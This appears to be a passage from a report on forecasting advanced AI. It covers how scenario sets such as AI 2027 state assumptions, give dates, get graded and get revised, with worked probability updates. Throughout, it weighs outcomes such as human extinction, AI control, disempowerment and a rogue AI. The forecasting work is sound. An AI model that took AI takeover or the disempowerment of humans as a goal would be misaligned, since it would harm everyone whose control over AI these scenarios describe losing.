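LEAP also asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert gave a 50% chance. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released. The question is still open, but that status alone doesn't show how close the suspension came to resolving it as "yes".

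### What happens to the middle outcomes

A direct question about extinction leaves out intermediate futures. The five-way question includes them, but the share they receive probably depends partly on how the outcomes are divided. In the academics' medians, the three middle outcomes hold 60 of the 75 points. Someone with no opinion who split 100% evenly among the five boxes would also put 60% in the middle three. Respondents gave each extreme far less than 20%, so they probably do find the extremes less likely, but it is hard to tell how much less. If AI Impacts had listed extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate boxes, the middle share would probably have shrunk.

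The survey's middle categories don't match intermediate futures either. "On balance bad" could include a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe, and "on balance good" could include lasting flourishing that came with great losses. The safety leaders had a similar problem with "disempowerment". One respondent wouldn't count a future in which AIs are in charge but human preferences still shape outcomes as disempowerment. Another put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. Both answers were included in the same median of 25%.

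Concentrated power is the intermediate outcome that such questions most often hide. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, while on average the group slightly favored spending less on misaligned AI. In the UCL survey, 3.9% named power concentration, slightly more than named existential risk. It was also one of the most common concerns among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. Because these samples have little in common, the agreement among them is stronger evidence than a large majority within any one of them would be.

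LEAP comes closest to estimating the chance of lasting authoritarian rule. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. This is a much better question than whether the outcome is "on balance bad" because it has a date, a threshold and an outside index of democracy to settle it. But it counts regimes in a single year, so it doesn't distinguish a dictatorship that collapses in 2045 from one that lasts a thousand years.

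## Publishing a scenario set and revising it

Most scenario sets are much harder to check than LEAP's question about the eight democracies. When forecasters later revise a date or a probability in one, readers often can't tell whether the forecasters have changed their minds about the world or only about how to define the outcome.

### What to state on publication

A scenario set should open by stating whether it aims to predict, explore or recommend. It should also give its publication date and the cutoff date for its evidence. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, revised them as AI changed, and names April 2025 as its cutoff. A reader in December 2026 therefore knows that the scenarios leave out the last 20 months of news.

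Assumptions, especially about policy, need as much care as outcome definitions. The AI Futures Project published dates for more than a year without settling whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged in August 2026 that the project's supplementary material implied they did, while some authors were assuming they didn't. The project's forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone comparing an older date with a newer one can't tell how much of the difference comes from that clarification.

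Authors should specify who must decide at each choice point and by when. If they withhold probabilities, they should explain why, because a lack of evidence should worry a reader more than a concern that numbers would distract people.

The authors should also state what would prove each scenario wrong. Nobody can check an outcome for 2100 until 2100, but the story leading to it can fail much earlier. For example, if AI can do nearly every office job in 2035 and American workers still receive about 60% of GDP, an early step in the story in *Gradual Disempowerment* has failed. Probabilities are harder to refute, since a 23% chance of narrow control isn't wrong just because narrow control happens. Authors can instead list events they consider less than 5% likely and promise to explain themselves if one occurs.

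### The most likely year and the median

While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the start of explosive AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027, his most likely year, partly "because it would be annoying to change", as Scott Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", but that advice was in a separate blog post, and many people saw only the title.

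In the invented forecast below, the single most likely year (the *mode*) comes two years before the median.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031–2040 | 23% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

The mode is 2027, with a 20% chance that AGI arrives that year, and the median is 2029. A forecaster who put 2027 in a title and gave the median in an interview a year later would seem to have pushed the forecast back two years, even though it hadn't changed.

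Several newspapers made this kind of comparison in the winter of 2025–26. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, objected that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared the project's old most likely year with the date its new model gave when every input was at its median. That date can differ from the median date across many simulations. Some newspapers also attributed the date to Kokotajlo, although the website's default settings were Lifland's. The project wrote to the publications, and the only one that answered denied any mistake.

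The newspapers correctly reported the direction of the change, since Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The project conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

Giving three dates prevents most of this confusion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) does this for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their earliest dates differ by five months and their latest by 40 years, which their medians alone would not show.

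A story also needs labels inside it that show how likely its details are. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose what it thought most likely for the large developments but had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the story's AI ends up with.

### How the authors' dates moved

The table gives the two authors' median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 entries are approximate because the project reported only that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

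| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author | (same range) |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025. In July, Lifland moved his to 2033 after the team corrected errors in its model and a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model, which the project released on December 31. Kokotajlo also cited better models, along with slightly slower progress than he had expected.

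The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, based on data that anyone can check. He also lowered the time horizon he considered necessary for full coding automation from three years to one, a personal judgment he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

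The forecasting company FutureSearch had worked on the original timelines and expected slower progress. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reviewed much the same evidence and moved the company's date for superhuman coding by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

The sharpest change came on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

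Lifland and his co-authors relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. From these estimates, they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

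A surprise of that size means the model, the measurement, or both were wrong. The team mostly blamed the model, although it couldn't settle on what was wrong with it. The measurement may be wrong too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speedup, its contribution would be only about 1.3-fold. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

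The team also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these extrapolations use data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look.

Over 19 months, Kokotajlo pushed his date for AGI back by almost three years, then brought it forward by about three. He and his colleagues gave reasons each time and left their old numbers online, which is good practice. But a policy that makes sense only if the latest median is right could stop making sense within two updates.

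### Grading a story against events

The best-known grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 post is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a forum user who spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The grader scored 35 statements about 2022 to 2024 from 0 (clearly wrong) to 2 (clearly right), and separately scored how hard each had been to predict. Nineteen were clearly right. The published totals list eight as partly right and six as wrong, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven. The share that were clearly right fell from seven of nine statements about 2022 to five of ten about 2023 and seven of 16 about 2024.

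Some of those statements were very vague. "The hype is building" became "In 2022, the hype is building", which adds a date but no way to measure hype. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, so the grading wasn't fully independent.

More people have graded *AI 2027*, and they measured different things. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% by August.

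The averaging method affects the result a great deal. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead would have given 75% in February, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. One category scored badly partly because reality had started behind the story. An *AI 2027* author explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the story began.

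For the descriptive passages, the AI Futures Project quoted its own text and added verdicts such as "seems correct" or "broadly accurate". It acknowledged some weak points, noting that one passage was already true at publication and that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not the three to nine months in the story. But nobody had defined in advance what "broadly accurate" would require.

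*AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an independent project, sorted 53 predictions into six groups in April 2026. It counted 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 22 were "emerging" or "not yet testable", and leaving those out raises the figure to 27 out of 31, or 87%. Both percentages are correct, so an admirer could quote 87% and a critic 51%.

Authors can prevent this by publishing the grading rule before the results come in. *State of AI Report* (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, reports that 48% of 69 forecasts were full hits, and also gives a total of 57% that counts partial hits as half. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

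Accurate predictions about 2025 and 2026 in *AI 2027* also provide little evidence about whether extinction or rule by a small group is the more likely ending, because both endings follow from the same events up to the committee's vote in late 2027. The early predictions mainly help readers judge how fast AI is advancing.

### Indicators and triggers

An *indicator* is an observable event, named in advance, that is more likely under some scenarios than others. If a new record on a coding test is equally likely whether humans keep or lose control of AI, it should not change the probabilities of those outcomes.

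Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, investment in computing power, and abilities that affect national security. Each area relates to a particular disagreement. For example, productivity statistics help show how quickly AI is spreading through the economy, and the share of AI research done by AI helps show whether AI will speed up its own development.

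Sarma and colleagues also propose two triggers for rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second would be hard to apply because "substantially" is undefined and AI companies hold the data. The researchers want these companies to develop standard measures but expect them to hesitate to share the results.

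The timing of a response should also depend on the area. Security measures should begin when a dangerous ability first appears in tests, before the product goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are visible, although governments need years to build the programs that would deliver it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these. The meaning of a threshold also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could instead commit to a review when a threshold is crossed, naming in advance the officials who must meet within 30 days and publish their decision.

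### Working through an update

The invented forecast for 2100 had seven categories, which are combined here into four groups: extinction or AI control (17%), narrow human control (23%), permanent broad control (15%) and changeable broad control (45%). The indicator is whether a verified international agreement to limit AI computing power is in force by the end of 2030. An agreement counts only if it includes the United States and China and each lets the other's inspectors into its largest data centers.

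For each group, the forecaster asks how likely such an agreement would be in a world heading for that outcome. Suppose the answers are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The overall chance of an agreement is then:

0.17 × 10% + 0.23 × 20% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.45 × 40% = 28.8%

If the agreement happens, each group's new probability is its share of that sum. For extinction or AI control, that is 1.7 ÷ 28.8, or about 6%.

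| | Extinction or AI control | Narrow control | Permanent broad control | Changeable broad control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 17% | 23% | 15% | 45% |
| Agreement by 2030 | 6% | 16% | 16% | 62% |
| No agreement by 2030 | 21% | 26% | 15% | 38% |

The 28.8% chance of an agreement is worth checking against other estimates, such as the 3–15% that *AI 2040* gives Plan A, a more demanding deal. A forecaster persuaded by that estimate might halve all four likelihoods. An agreement would still change the scenario probabilities to 6, 16, 16 and 62%, because only the ratios between the likelihoods matter once it has happened. But the absence of an agreement would be weaker evidence, raising the probability of extinction or AI control only to 19%.

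Changing the ratios matters much more.

| Likelihood of an agreement under each group | Extinction or AI control | Narrow control | Permanent broad control | Changeable broad control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, 20, 30, 40% | 6% | 16% | 16% | 62% |
| 5, 15, 30, 50% | 3% | 11% | 14% | 72% |
| 30, 30, 40, 40% | 14% | 19% | 17% | 50% |
| 40, 20, 30, 40% | 20% | 14% | 13% | 53% |
| 10, 40, 30, 40% | 5% | 28% | 13% | 54% |

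In the fourth row, governments often sign because a rogue AI has already frightened them, so news of an agreement slightly raises the estimated probabilities of extinction and AI control. In the last row, a government that wants to keep AI for itself can also use the inspectors' powers, which makes narrow control more likely. The same treaty could therefore lower the probability of the worst group to 3% or raise it to 20%.

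Forecasters should publish the likelihoods before the event, when they don't yet know which answer they will want. They should also avoid counting one development several times. A summit, a signed treaty and a first inspection are closely connected, so a forecaster who has already updated on the treaty should update on the inspection only to the extent that it was still in doubt.

### A one-page template

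The entries below use the running example. An author would replace them and attach the full definitions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and version | Who Controls Advanced AI in 2100, version 1 |
| Purpose | Prediction, to advise a government on who should control the most powerful AI |
| Dates | Evidence up to December 1, 2026; next review March 1, 2027 |
| Outcomes | Seven categories, judged at the end of 2100, with a test for "control" and "permanent" |
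| Assumptions | Governments act as the authors expect, including in response to accidents |
| Choice point | The American president and Chinese leaders decide by 2029 whether to admit each other's inspectors |
| Probabilities | Extinction or AI control 17%, narrow control 23%, permanent broad control 15%, changeable broad control 45% |
| Conditional probabilities | With an agreement by 2030: 6, 16, 16, 62%. Without one: 21, 26, 15, 38% |
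| Confidence | Low: little direct evidence, and experts disagree widely |
| Indicator | Verified compute agreement by the end of 2030; likelihoods 10, 20, 30, 40% |
| Early review | Within 30 days if AI completes a software project lasting several weeks without help |
| Evidence against a story | Gradual loss of influence: AI can do nearly all office work by 2035, but labor's share of GDP hasn't fallen |
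| Grading | An outside grader, every January; half credit for partial hits; untestable claims listed separately |
| Revision log | Date, old figure, new figure, evidence, and any change of definition |
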